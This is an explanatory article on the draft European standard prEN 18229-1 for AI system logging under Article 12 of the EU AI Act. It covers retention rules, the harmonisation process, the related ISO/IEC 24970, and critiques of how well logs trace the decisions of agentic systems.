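# prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging for AI systems

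## The legal duty to keep logs and the standard written to meet it

prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A log, in this setting, is a record of events that an AI system generates automatically. The purpose of the draft is to show companies, in technical terms, how to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI in the European Union. Two standards organisations share responsibility for it: the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drew up the text.

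The draft appeared as Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and covers logging only, since transparency and human oversight now have drafts of their own. On 28 May 2026 it went out to the national standards bodies for comments and a vote. The cover warns that the document is not yet a European Standard and may not be referred to as one, and that it can change without notice. CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

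### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool under its own brand is a provider, and an employer that runs applications through the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it under its own name is both.

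The Commission notes in the same overview that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so they may struggle to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. A log can preserve what the system received, what it returned and which version was running, so that somebody can check later, though it does not supply the reason for the decision. According to *Recital 71*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, records and technical documentation are needed to assess whether a system complies with the Act and to follow how it performs once it is on the market.

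Article 12(1) of the AI Act, reproduced with the Act's definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over the lifetime of the system. The provider must build this capability into the product, while other articles set out the duty to keep the resulting logs. A CV-sorting tool with no logging function would fail Article 12 even if the recruiter kept careful handwritten notes, and so would a tool that lost its logging function in an update three years after going on sale.

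Article 12(2) requires logs that make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The logs must capture events relevant to three aims.

One aim of logging is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. "Presenting a risk" is a term from EU product-safety law. For AI systems, it means a potential to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. Suppose a CV-sorting tool starts to reject nearly every applicant with a year's gap in employment, which disadvantages parents returning to work. The provider can use the logged inputs and scores to find the pattern and see when it began. A substantial modification is a change after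 market entry that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the provider makes an unplanned switch to a new underlying model that does not meet the Act's accuracy requirements, version numbers in the log show when the switch took place and which applicants each model scored.

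Another aim is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how a system performs once in use. For example, a credit-scoring system may be built on data from years of low interest rates. When rates rise, the applicants change, and its scores may no longer predict defaults as well. Engineers call this drift. *Record-keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, gives drift detection as its example of logging for post-market monitoring. To detect drift in the credit-scoring system, the provider would compare logged inputs and scores with those from its original tests.

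The remaining aim is to help deployers monitor the system, which Article 26(5) requires them to do on the basis of the provider's instructions. For example, a university's exam-scoring software might fail to read forty scanned scripts and give each of them the lowest mark. Those marks would look like any others, but if the software logs the reading errors, staff can find the forty students before the results go out. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

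The Act offers no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. Detecting drift, for example, might require logging every input or only daily averages, and the wording of Article 12(2) allows either. Article 12(3) adds a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The draft standard is largely an attempt to fill this gap.

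The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the date from which Article 12 applies but did not change the wording of that article or of the articles on keeping logs. It also created a possible exception for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. Where such a law gives equivalent or higher protection, the Commission can limit specific duties under the AI Act, including logging, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

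### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) places a parallel duty on deployers. Each duty covers only the logs that the party controls, which depends largely on where the system runs. The employer will usually hold the CV-sorting tool's logs if the tool runs on the employer's own servers, and the provider will usually hold them if the employer uses the tool through the provider's website. Flux Point Studios, a vendor that publishes a guide to Article 12, warns deployers against relying solely on their supplier's logs, because systems routinely outlast the software contract.

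According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. There is no fixed maximum. However, some logs, such as those of a recruitment tool, contain a lot of personal data, which European law generally forbids organisations to keep for longer than they need. A provider therefore has to justify a long period to the data protection authority and a short one to the authority that enforces the AI Act. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law.

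Under Article 21(2), if a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give the authority access to the automatically generated logs that the provider controls.

Providers must keep technical documentation much longer than logs. Article 18 requires them to keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, together with papers such as the quality management documentation and the declaration of conformity. The documentation describes how the provider designed, trained and tested the system, while the logs record what it did on a given day.

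Because the two periods differ, logs may be deleted while a system's documentation is still available. If an applicant learns nine months after a rejection that a CV-sorting tool had scored her application, an investigator could still obtain the tool's design documents and test results, but the record of her own case might be gone. Deleting it would have been lawful if six months was an appropriate period for that tool, which is open to argument because people often discover discrimination in hiring late. Six months is the minimum, and a provider that applies it to every system by default is taking a risk.

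### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that this method, known as the "New Approach", dates from 1985. Under it, legislation sets essential requirements and standards supply the technical detail.

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal European Commission decision that names the legal requirements for the standards to cover. The request for the AI Act lists ten subjects, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. One is record-keeping through logging, and the others include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

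JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then does the drafting. Its members are experts from industry, research and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts stay in line with the Act, but they do not write the text. Outsiders see little of this work, which has drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, the European Ombudsman reported having asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations develop the AI standards more openly.

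When a draft is ready, it goes to enquiry, where the national bodies collect comments and vote. Enquiry on prEN 18229-1 began in May 2026. JTC 21 revises the text in light of the comments, and a second national vote, the Formal Vote, normally follows before publication. The members of CEN and CENELEC must then adopt the European Standard as a national standard without changing it. These members come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

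Publication alone gives the standard no effect under the AI Act. The Commission must first review the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then treat a system that conforms to the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof from the provider to the authority.

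Use of the standard is voluntary. A provider can design its logging another way and show in its own documentation that it satisfies Article 12. Some manufacturers have less choice, however. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems. Those requirements include logging, so the lack of a logging standard could by itself force such a manufacturer to pay for an outside assessment.

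How far the presumption extends depends on Annex ZA of prEN 18229-1. According to its title, the annex covers the relationship between the standard and the AI Act requirements that the standard aims to cover. Annexes of this kind map legal requirements to clauses of the standard, according to the Commission's FAQ, so a provider can look up which clauses it must satisfy to claim the presumption for, say, Article 12(1). CEN labels the annex "informative", meaning that it adds no technical requirements. It still matters legally because Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, grants the presumption only to the extent that a standard covers the requirement in question.

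Article 40 also appears to leave the retention duties outside the presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, it refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter. Article 12 is in that section, but Articles 18, 19, 21 and 26 are in Section 3. On that reading, a provider that followed the finished logging standard would gain the presumption for its system's ability to log, but would still have to show separately that it kept the logs long enough. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 40 mentions a presumption for both sections, and the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process concerns quality management, which is a Section 3 duty.

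That standard is EN 18286. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The earlier dates come from CEN's catalogue entries for the draft, *prEN 18286* (2026), and the finished text, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

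| Step | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18229-1 (logging) |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Formal Vote closes | 11 June 2026 | After the enquiry |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Harmonised standard takes effect | 14 October 2026 | After publication and Commission review |

On 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), all the other standards the Commission had requested for the Act were still in development. A provider that builds its logging to prEN 18229-1 today therefore gains no presumption of conformity, and the clauses it follows may change before publication.

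## What the draft requires a provider to log

### Events and traceability

The May 2026 draft bases its requirements on events. CEN defines an event as any change of state, or a change in a particular set of circumstances. An expected change that does not occur also counts. For example, if a recruitment tool normally checks its own scores for bias every Monday, a missed check is an event.

Under clause 5.1, logs record events according to pre-defined criteria, which means that somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger an entry. The clause gives examples of changes that can qualify:

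- changes in inputs, such as a temperature reading or a device switching from on to off
- changes in performance, in the use of computing resources or in the accuracy of predictions
- changes in security status
- changes in data storage or data quality

Several of these examples suit industrial equipment better than software that reads documents, so providers of such software will have to work out the equivalents for their own systems. For a credit-scoring system, a new application is a change in inputs, and a rise in the share of applications with no income figure is a change in data quality.

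VDE's *EU AI Act*, an article the German electrical engineering association published in December 2025, describes an earlier version of the draft that divided events into internal changes, such as sensor values, and external ones, such as changes in the users or the environment. Clause 5.1 no longer makes that distinction. Its examples do not mention users or the environment, although the definition of an event is broad enough to include them.

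The other central term is traceability, which Article 12(2) of the AI Act requires but does not define. Under the draft's definition, which applies for the purposes of Article 12, the logs must allow a competent authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a fairly limited test. A log could show that the right version of a recruitment tool ranked applicants for the right kind of job without showing why one of them was ranked fortieth.

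*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much more a log would need to contain to answer that last question. It covers systems in which several steps, such as model calls and database searches, lead to one decision. To find out which step caused the outcome, an investigator can change one step and rerun the ones after it. Mahale tried this on a simple four-step model in which two steps were designed to have no effect on the outcome. When the later steps made fresh random choices, one of the steps with no effect received the same score as the decisive step on every run. When the later steps reused their original random choices, the steps with no effect correctly scored zero, but the decisive step also scored zero on about one run in ten. The second method is better, but an investigator can use it only if the log has preserved the original random choices, which the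 draft's definition of traceability does not clearly require.

### Setting the level of traceability

Clause 5.2 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. Its logging must serve the three aims of Article 12(2) and, where relevant, comply with the special rules on remote biometric identification.

The provider must then determine how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose. This includes considering hazardous situations, in which people, property or the environment face a potential source of harm. The provider identifies these through risk management, which is covered in a companion draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management*. Table 1 of the logging draft links characteristics of these situations to additional requirements.

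Under the first row of Table 1, if a harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. The row gives no number of months, so the provider has to estimate in advance how long a harm might stay hidden. An insulin pump that delivers the wrong dose may injure a patient within hours, and doctors will probably notice, but discrimination in hiring can go unnoticed for years. Such discrimination still counts as harm because the draft's definition includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it.

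The draft's definitions do not cover "irreversible". A provider could argue that a job applicant's rejection is reversible because she can apply elsewhere, or irreversible because the job she wanted has gone to someone else. The row also goes beyond Article 12, which sets no retention period, and could require a provider to keep personal data for much longer than the legal minimum of six months.

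### Whether logging must start before market entry

Article 12 requires logging over the "lifetime" of the system, a word the Act does not define. The draft refers to the "life cycle", which it defines as the period from inception through retirement. A note to its definition of an event adds that events are detected during product development, field tests and conformity assessment, as well as after the system enters the market.

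Clause 5.2 can be read broadly as requiring every version of a system that runs, including test versions, to produce logs. The maker of a recruitment tool would then need logs from its development tests and from any trial with a pilot customer. This reading is more sensible than the literal one, which would require automatic logging from inception. That is impossible because no system exists yet to generate a log.

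There is some support for this. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the standards are expected to cover every phase from inception onwards. The law firm CMS, in *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, lists traceability throughout the lifecycle among the aims of the logging standard requested by the Commission. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a similar view in its guide to record-keeping, which drew on an earlier version of the draft. AESIA also notes that Annex IV of the Act already requires test logs in the technical documentation, so providers must keep some records of development however Article 12 is interpreted.

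However, the narrower reading fits the Act better. Recital 71 distinguishes between how a system was developed and how it performs throughout its lifetime, and mentions automatic logs in connection with the lifetime. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before market entry from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. The draft's definition of traceability also supports this reading, since it involves a comparison with the version placed on the market, which does not exist during development.

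The difference matters to a provider that wants the presumption of conformity. If it switches logging on only at launch, it may satisfy Article 12 but not clause 5.2. The European Commission's standardisation request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), bars the standard from contradicting the Act's scope and requires it to clearly separate clauses that are necessary for legal compliance from those that are not. If JTC 21 does want logs from development, Annex ZA would be the natural place to state that Article 12 does not require them. In the meantime, a cautious provider would at least log its field tests, because these often involve real people and the results give it a baseline for later performance.

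### Choosing, storing and protecting log entries

The free sample of the draft ends partway through the first row of Table 1. DIN, the German standards body, sells CEN's full text from €90.50. Public information about the later clauses comes from their titles, a short introduction and the accounts of outside readers such as VDE, whose article predates the May 2026 text.

Clause 5.3 is about identifying the events to log. According to VDE, the draft has providers do this through their risk management activities. The draft's introduction refers to requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged", which suggests a method more than a fixed list. The JRC had warned that no general standard could list every event for every product, because the right choice depends on a system's use, its risks and the volume of data it generates. It recommended a logging plan, criteria for choosing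 events, and a small common core of entries such as timestamps, version numbers and user actions. The titles do not make clear whether the draft contains such a core.

AESIA's guide shows how the choice might work in practice. The provider reviews the measures it has taken against each risk, decides whether it needs evidence of a particular event, and documents the decision. The provider will need to repeat this process, because clause 5.3.2 of the draft covers "continual reassessment". For example, if a recruitment tool goes on sale in a country where parents often take three years of leave, its provider may need to start logging how the tool treats career gaps.

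Clause 5.4 covers storage and retention, followed by log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and de-identification as removing the link between data and a person. Both terms would fit these topics. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) calls for unalterable logs of safety-relevant functions, with synchronised clocks and a means of detecting tampering. This recommendation carries some weight because Bisconti is listed as chair among the experts involved in CEN's draft. AESIA recommends recording who has accessed the logs and documenting every deletion. It also warns against destroying records that are part of a legal process.

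These aims can conflict, because names can't be removed later from a log that nobody can alter. Providers may therefore have to store identities separately from the main log from the start.

Clause 5.5 sets out five groups of events. Two concern hazardous situations, and the others concern potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and support for deployers. The titles do not clearly distinguish the two hazard groups. Both mention AI systems presenting a risk, and the second also mentions dangers to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The edition of CEN's draft that DIN sells lists a summary table of events to log, which may clarify the difference.

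Clause 6 covers the technical documentation and the instructions for use. In the technical documentation, AESIA suggests that providers explain which events they chose to log, why, and how long they keep the records. Article 13 of the Act already requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Without that information, an employer might be unable to tell a routine log entry from a warning.

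### Extra rules for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The CEN draft distinguishes two forms. In one-to-many identification, police might check a suspect's photograph against a database of known criminals. In many-to-one identification, a system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

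Article 12(3), as reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the logs of these systems to record at least four things. Clause 5.6 of the draft has a subclause for each.

The logs must record the date and time at which each use starts and ends. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing identification. Under this definition, a station camera that scans faces from six in the morning until midnight has one use that day, however many people walk past.

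They must also record the reference database against which the system checked its input. Watchlists change, so the database's name may not be enough to establish whether a particular person was on it at the time of the check. Bisconti and Galisai want investigators to be able to reconstruct the datasets used for enrolment (adding people to the database) and the thresholds applied. A threshold is the degree of similarity at which the system reports a match. Article 12(3) does not mention thresholds, although a low one can produce many false matches.

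The log needs to include input data only if the search led to a match. This limits how many passers-by have their faces stored, but it also means that a log with only the minimum content cannot show which wanted people the system missed.

The logs must identify the people who verified the results. Article 14(5) generally forbids a deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so some logs in those fields may list fewer than two people.

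### An illustration: a CV-ranking system

In an invented example, a software company sells a CV-ranking system to employers. In March it releases an update containing a new language model from an outside supplier. After the update, applicants with a career gap of more than a year receive lower scores for reasons unrelated to the job, and the share of them shortlisted falls from 30% to 20%.

The fault could lie in several places. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems typically work. The software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The updated system might be misreading employment dates, or it might be reading them correctly and marking applicants down for an employment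 gap. The final score alone would not show which was happening, so the provider would want to log the output of each stage. Punzi and colleagues also found that companies building on someone else's model can struggle to get technical information about it, which is a good reason to log at least which version of the supplier's model handled each CV.

The groups of events in clause 5.5 might then call for entries like these. They are illustrations, not wording from the draft.

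| Group of events | Useful log entries in this case |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations (5.5.2 and 5.5.3) | Employment dates extracted from each CV; each applicant's score and rank; a scheduled bias check that did not run |
| Potential substantial modifications (5.5.4) | Time of the update; old and new versions of the software and the supplier's model; changed settings |
| Post-market monitoring (5.5.5) | Weekly scores and shortlisting rates for applicants with and without gaps, for comparison with the original tests |
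| Support for deployers (5.5.6) | Warnings about CVs that the system could not read; a notice that the version has changed; cases in which a recruiter overrode the ranking |

AESIA gives the example of a similar system, which evaluates employees for promotion. The log AESIA suggests for it also records which user took each action and the justification for each decision. In the CV case, the justifications could show whether recruiters simply followed the ranking.

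Six months of logs might not be enough to find the problem. Suppose that one employer receives 20 applicants with long career gaps each month, and that the number shortlisted falls from about six to about four after the update. A drop that small could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test at the 5% significance level, an analyst would need records of roughly 290 such applicants from before the update and 290 from after it, which is nearly 15 months of logs on each side. An employer that deletes its logs after six months never has records of more than about 120 such applicants. By the end of September, it has also deleted everything from before the update, so it has nothing to compare the new scores with.

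The provider could reach 290 such applicants in under two weeks by pooling logs from fifty employers of that size. But it may not have those logs if the system runs on the employers' own servers.

If the provider judges a lost job opportunity to be irreversible harm, Table 1 would require it to plan for a longer retention period. De-identified logs would be easier to justify keeping and would be enough to reveal the drop in shortlisting rates. But they would not help an applicant who complains later, because nobody could match her to her record. The provider could keep full records for as long as applicants can bring a discrimination claim, and de-identified records for as long as it needs them to compare versions.

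## The technical logging standard that the draft relies on

prEN 18229-1 relies for its engineering detail on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Two worldwide bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are developing it through their joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which means that some or all of its content counts as requirements of the European draft. A provider that wants to follow prEN 18229-1 will therefore need both documents.

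### Who writes which part

Within JTC 21, Working Group 4 (foundational and societal aspects) drafts prEN 18229-1, according to CEN's catalogue. Working Group 3 (engineering aspects) handles ISO/IEC 24970 on the European side.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this split as deliberate. The international standard specifies the technique, and the European one places it within the regulatory framework and supplies the annex that supports the presumption of conformity. This follows the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have cooperated since 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. The agreement lets European standards refer to international ones or adopt them in full, as the European Commission notes in its FAQ. CEN is doing both with the international logging standard.

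ISO/IEC 24970 would not be enough by itself to meet Article 12. Its general requirements cover events relevant to risk and monitoring, but they do not specifically mention substantial modifications, which prEN 18229-1 covers in a separate clause. It also lets people create log entries by hand, whereas Article 12 requires automatic recording.

The two documents also use some terms differently. In the international draft, an "AI provider" is any organisation whose products or services use AI systems. A recruitment agency that buys a CV-sorting tool and uses it for clients fits that description, but under the AI Act it is a deployer. This could cause mistakes because the international draft has separate clauses on log access for AI providers and AI users.

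National bodies voted on the international draft from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) records the close of voting on 11 February. According to Smith, the text had reached the final draft stage by 5 June. It still appears to be unpublished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as a final draft in September, and CEN's project entry at DIN still had the final-draft label FprEN in mid-November.

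CEN plans to publish its version on 14 June 2027, two weeks after the planned date for prEN 18229-1. Unless ISO and IEC publish theirs first, prEN 18229-1 could come out before the document it relies on.

### How the logging system works

The freely available clauses of ISO/IEC 24970 come from the November 2025 draft, so the final draft may differ. They describe a logging component that captures events and turns them into log entries. This component can be part of the AI system or a separate service connected to it. The draft does not prescribe particular software or hardware.

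A log entry can contain a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. For example, if exam-scoring software fails to read a page, it might record the time, the name of its handwriting-recognition component, an error code, the script number and a high severity rating. Staff could then search for severe errors without reading every entry.

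Clause 6 of CEN's edition requires an organisation to consider risk when it determines which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. The organisation must record the relevant inputs and outputs as often as it needs to in order to manage the risk, within technical limits. The rate can vary, for example by rising during a cyberattack.

This clause of the draft recommends timestamps but does not require them. If an entry has a timestamp, its precision must suit the event. A surgical robot may need times accurate to a few milliseconds, while the nearest second is probably enough for a loan application.

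Clause 7 groups logging triggers into three kinds. The events in this table come from clause titles and the catalogue's summary, and the examples are illustrative.

| Kind of trigger | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes | A loan application gives a monthly income of €4 million |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool the model), unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift | A credit-scoring system built for one country receives applications from another |
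| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | A surgeon takes over from a robot's automated function |

The second kind depends on other software, because a log can record unwanted bias only if something tests for it. It is unclear from the titles whether the standard requires such a test.

### What the entries contain and who can read them

Clause 8 separates required information from recommended information, but VDE's summary does not distinguish between them. The summary lists error codes and messages, the severity and impact of the error, and the steps the system took to recover, such as retrying or alerting the user. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

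Most of these items concern errors. That suits a machine that breaks down, but a hiring tool can discriminate without producing an error message. Evidence of the discrimination would then have to come from records of ordinary requests and outcomes, or from a bias monitor.

VDE reports that organisations should keep logs long term only where regulatory or legal purposes require it, with secure backups. Officially adopted rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. Outsiders can access the logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

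Annex A gives an example of a data model that organisations can adapt for their own logs. The annex is informative, and the standard imposes no fixed format. Providers can therefore fit logging to very different products, but an authority that investigates ten recruitment tools may have to deal with ten formats. A provider can still be consistent within its own products, and Punzi and colleagues include among their compliance questions whether the logs use a standardised format and whether the provider has indexed them so that investigators can search them.

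### Limits of foresight and the cost of logging

The introduction to the international draft says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", because logging needs often emerge only in use and can change later as users, conditions or other AI systems change. It leaves open whether AI systems can adapt their own logging or whether people must reconfigure it.

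This is a good reason for the continual reassessment in prEN 18229-1, but reassessment can only change what is logged from then on. If a provider realises in October that it should have been logging a certain input since January, it cannot recover the nine months of missing entries. Logging too much at first and cutting back later is safer from an investigator's point of view, though it costs more and may conflict with data protection law.

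According to the same introduction, logging adds complexity and expense, increases the system's footprint and can slow it down. The size of these effects depends heavily on the data. A credit-scoring system that logs 10,000 applications a day at 20 kilobytes each produces about 36 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a memory stick. A traffic-control system that stores continuous video at five megabits per second produces almost 10 terabytes per camera in the same period, so its provider has a strong incentive to save only selected clips.

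The draft permits such choices, but the technical documentation must, as applicable, explain and justify the criteria for choosing events and the limits on memory, storage and processing power. It must also specify what the system does if the log fills up. A system that then overwrites its oldest entries might destroy the record of how a fault began.

### What the other two references supply

prEN 18229-1 has two more normative references. One is the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, which went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. It is the source of the hazardous situations that determine much of the logging. Under this draft, as CEN sets it out, a provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause, reduces the risks and checks whether the measures work. The provider also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, since the draft prescribes no levels.

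A risk missed at this stage can also leave gaps in the log. If the provider of an exam-scoring system never considers that poor scans could lower a student's mark, it may have no reason to record scan quality. prEN 18228 includes clauses on collecting and reviewing information after market entry, which should catch some omissions, but only once the system is in use.

The other reference is EN 18286, a quality management standard that deals with how the provider organises its work. prEN 18229-1 takes its basic definition of traceability from it and adds a note on Article 12. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, EN 18286 fills a gap in the Act, which requires a documented quality management system but doesn't set out a detailed standard for one. The British standards body BSI has published it as BS EN 18286:2026.

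In the exam-scoring case, a provider could use prEN 18228 to identify unreadable scans as a hazard and prEN 18229-1 to decide to log reading errors. It would use ISO/IEC 24970 to design the log entries, and could make a named team responsible for reviewing them through its quality management system.

Some references between these standards are out of date. prEN 18228 refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old title, which includes transparency and human oversight. prEN 18229-1 cites EN 18286 as a final draft, although CEN and CENELEC have since adopted it. Both references are easy to correct, but a change to the definition of a hazardous situation in one draft could alter what providers must log under another.

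### Does anything fix a minimum content?

Mahale, whose experiment on tracing decisions appears above, also criticises the legal framework. The Act lists minimum log content only for remote biometric identification and leaves the detail to the standard. The Commission's standardisation request, known as M/613, does not fill the gap. Its specification for record-keeping is 32 words long by Mahale's count, and it refers back to the Act by calling for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

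He is right about the wording, but the circularity is less serious than it sounds. Leaving the detail to standards bodies is normal under the New Approach, and M/613 uses the same formula for several other subjects. Difficulty is more likely to arise when the Commission reviews the finished standard, because it will have to judge whether the logging is sufficient, and neither Article 12 nor the request specifies how much is enough.

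Mahale had not read prEN 18229-1 and acknowledged that its content might narrow his argument, which it does to some extent. The European draft has clauses on five groups of events, and the international one has a clause titled "Required information". A provider that follows both will probably face some minimum requirement, depending on how prEN 18229-1 applies that clause. The requirement will not bind providers that choose another way to comply with Article 12.

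*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) presents an automated tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the Act. The tool treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. Article 12 contains no such list, though these fields are sensible for many systems. The tool also flags logging that records only samples, whereas ISO/IEC 24970 allows different logging frequencies for streaming data. A traffic-control system that saves one video frame per second might follow the international draft and still fail the tool's check.

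### AI agents and the step that caused a decision

Mahale's other criticism concerns AI agents, which reach a decision through a series of steps like those in his experiment. Suppose a bank's lending agent retrieves an applicant's file, checks a credit register, uses a model to assess the results and then refuses the loan. The Act requires technical documentation explaining how the components fit together in general, but it does not expressly require a record of how they interacted in this case. The log may therefore not show whether the refusal came from an outdated file or a poor assessment.

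Mahale proposes twelve requirements for logs that investigators could use to answer such questions. Some let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of steps, and others let the investigator replay it with one step changed. ISO/IEC 24970 partly supports reconstruction but not this kind of replay.

| What Mahale wants recorded | What the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 provides |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and the links between them | Entries should follow the order of events where feasible; logs must link events if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible |
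| The type of each step | An entry can include its source and a code for the type of event |
| The inputs and outputs of each step | Communication between the system and its components is a possible source of log information |
| The random choices made during the run | No mention in the general requirements |
| The exact software and hardware | No express requirement; a log can include a snapshot of the system's state |

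A provider could therefore record the lending agent's whole sequence under the draft. Whether it has to depends on its own assessment of risk and feasibility, which gives it a lot of discretion.

Replay is much harder. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times with its random sampling turned off. It gave 80 different answers because server load affected the calculations. An investigator who reruns the lending agent and gets a different decision would need to know whether the changed step or the servers caused it.

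Mahale estimates that recording how each random choice was generated adds no overhead if the provider designs for it, but that this record cannot be added afterwards. Storing the probabilities behind each of the model's choices adds a lot of overhead. He also wants these logs kept for ten years, as long as the technical documentation, but he has not analysed whether data protection law would allow it. No provider has yet tried to meet the full specification.

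None of this shows that the drafts fall short of Article 12. prEN 18229-1 sets only a limited test of traceability, and Mahale accepts that the Act does not require logs to attribute an output to an internal cause. His case is stronger under other articles. For example, Article 73(6) requires providers to investigate serious incidents, and an investigation into a lending agent could easily fail for lack of a detailed log.

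Agents raise a further problem when several companies supply the parts of a system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that there may be no single log that captures the complete decision, because each agent holds part of the evidence. It proposes a common protocol for tracing decisions across agents but does not yet specify it formally. Until such a protocol exists, the bank's supplier could record each request to an outside service, along with the answer and the service's version, as Punzi and colleagues suggest. This record would show what the credit register returned, but not why it returned that answer.

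### Logs that do not support oversight

A complete log can also leave a supervisor unable to answer a simple question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two AI agents at one company. The first is allowed to read confidential information about a deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log records that the first agent read the file and the second sent a message, both with permission. It does not record whether the message contained information from the file, which determines whether the company broke its own confidentiality barrier.

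Janssen argues that a log can settle such a question only if it records the legally relevant category of each event, such as access to confidential information, and the relation between the events, such as the flow of information from one to the other. A log without this information might satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 but fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Making the log tamper-proof would not supply the missing information.

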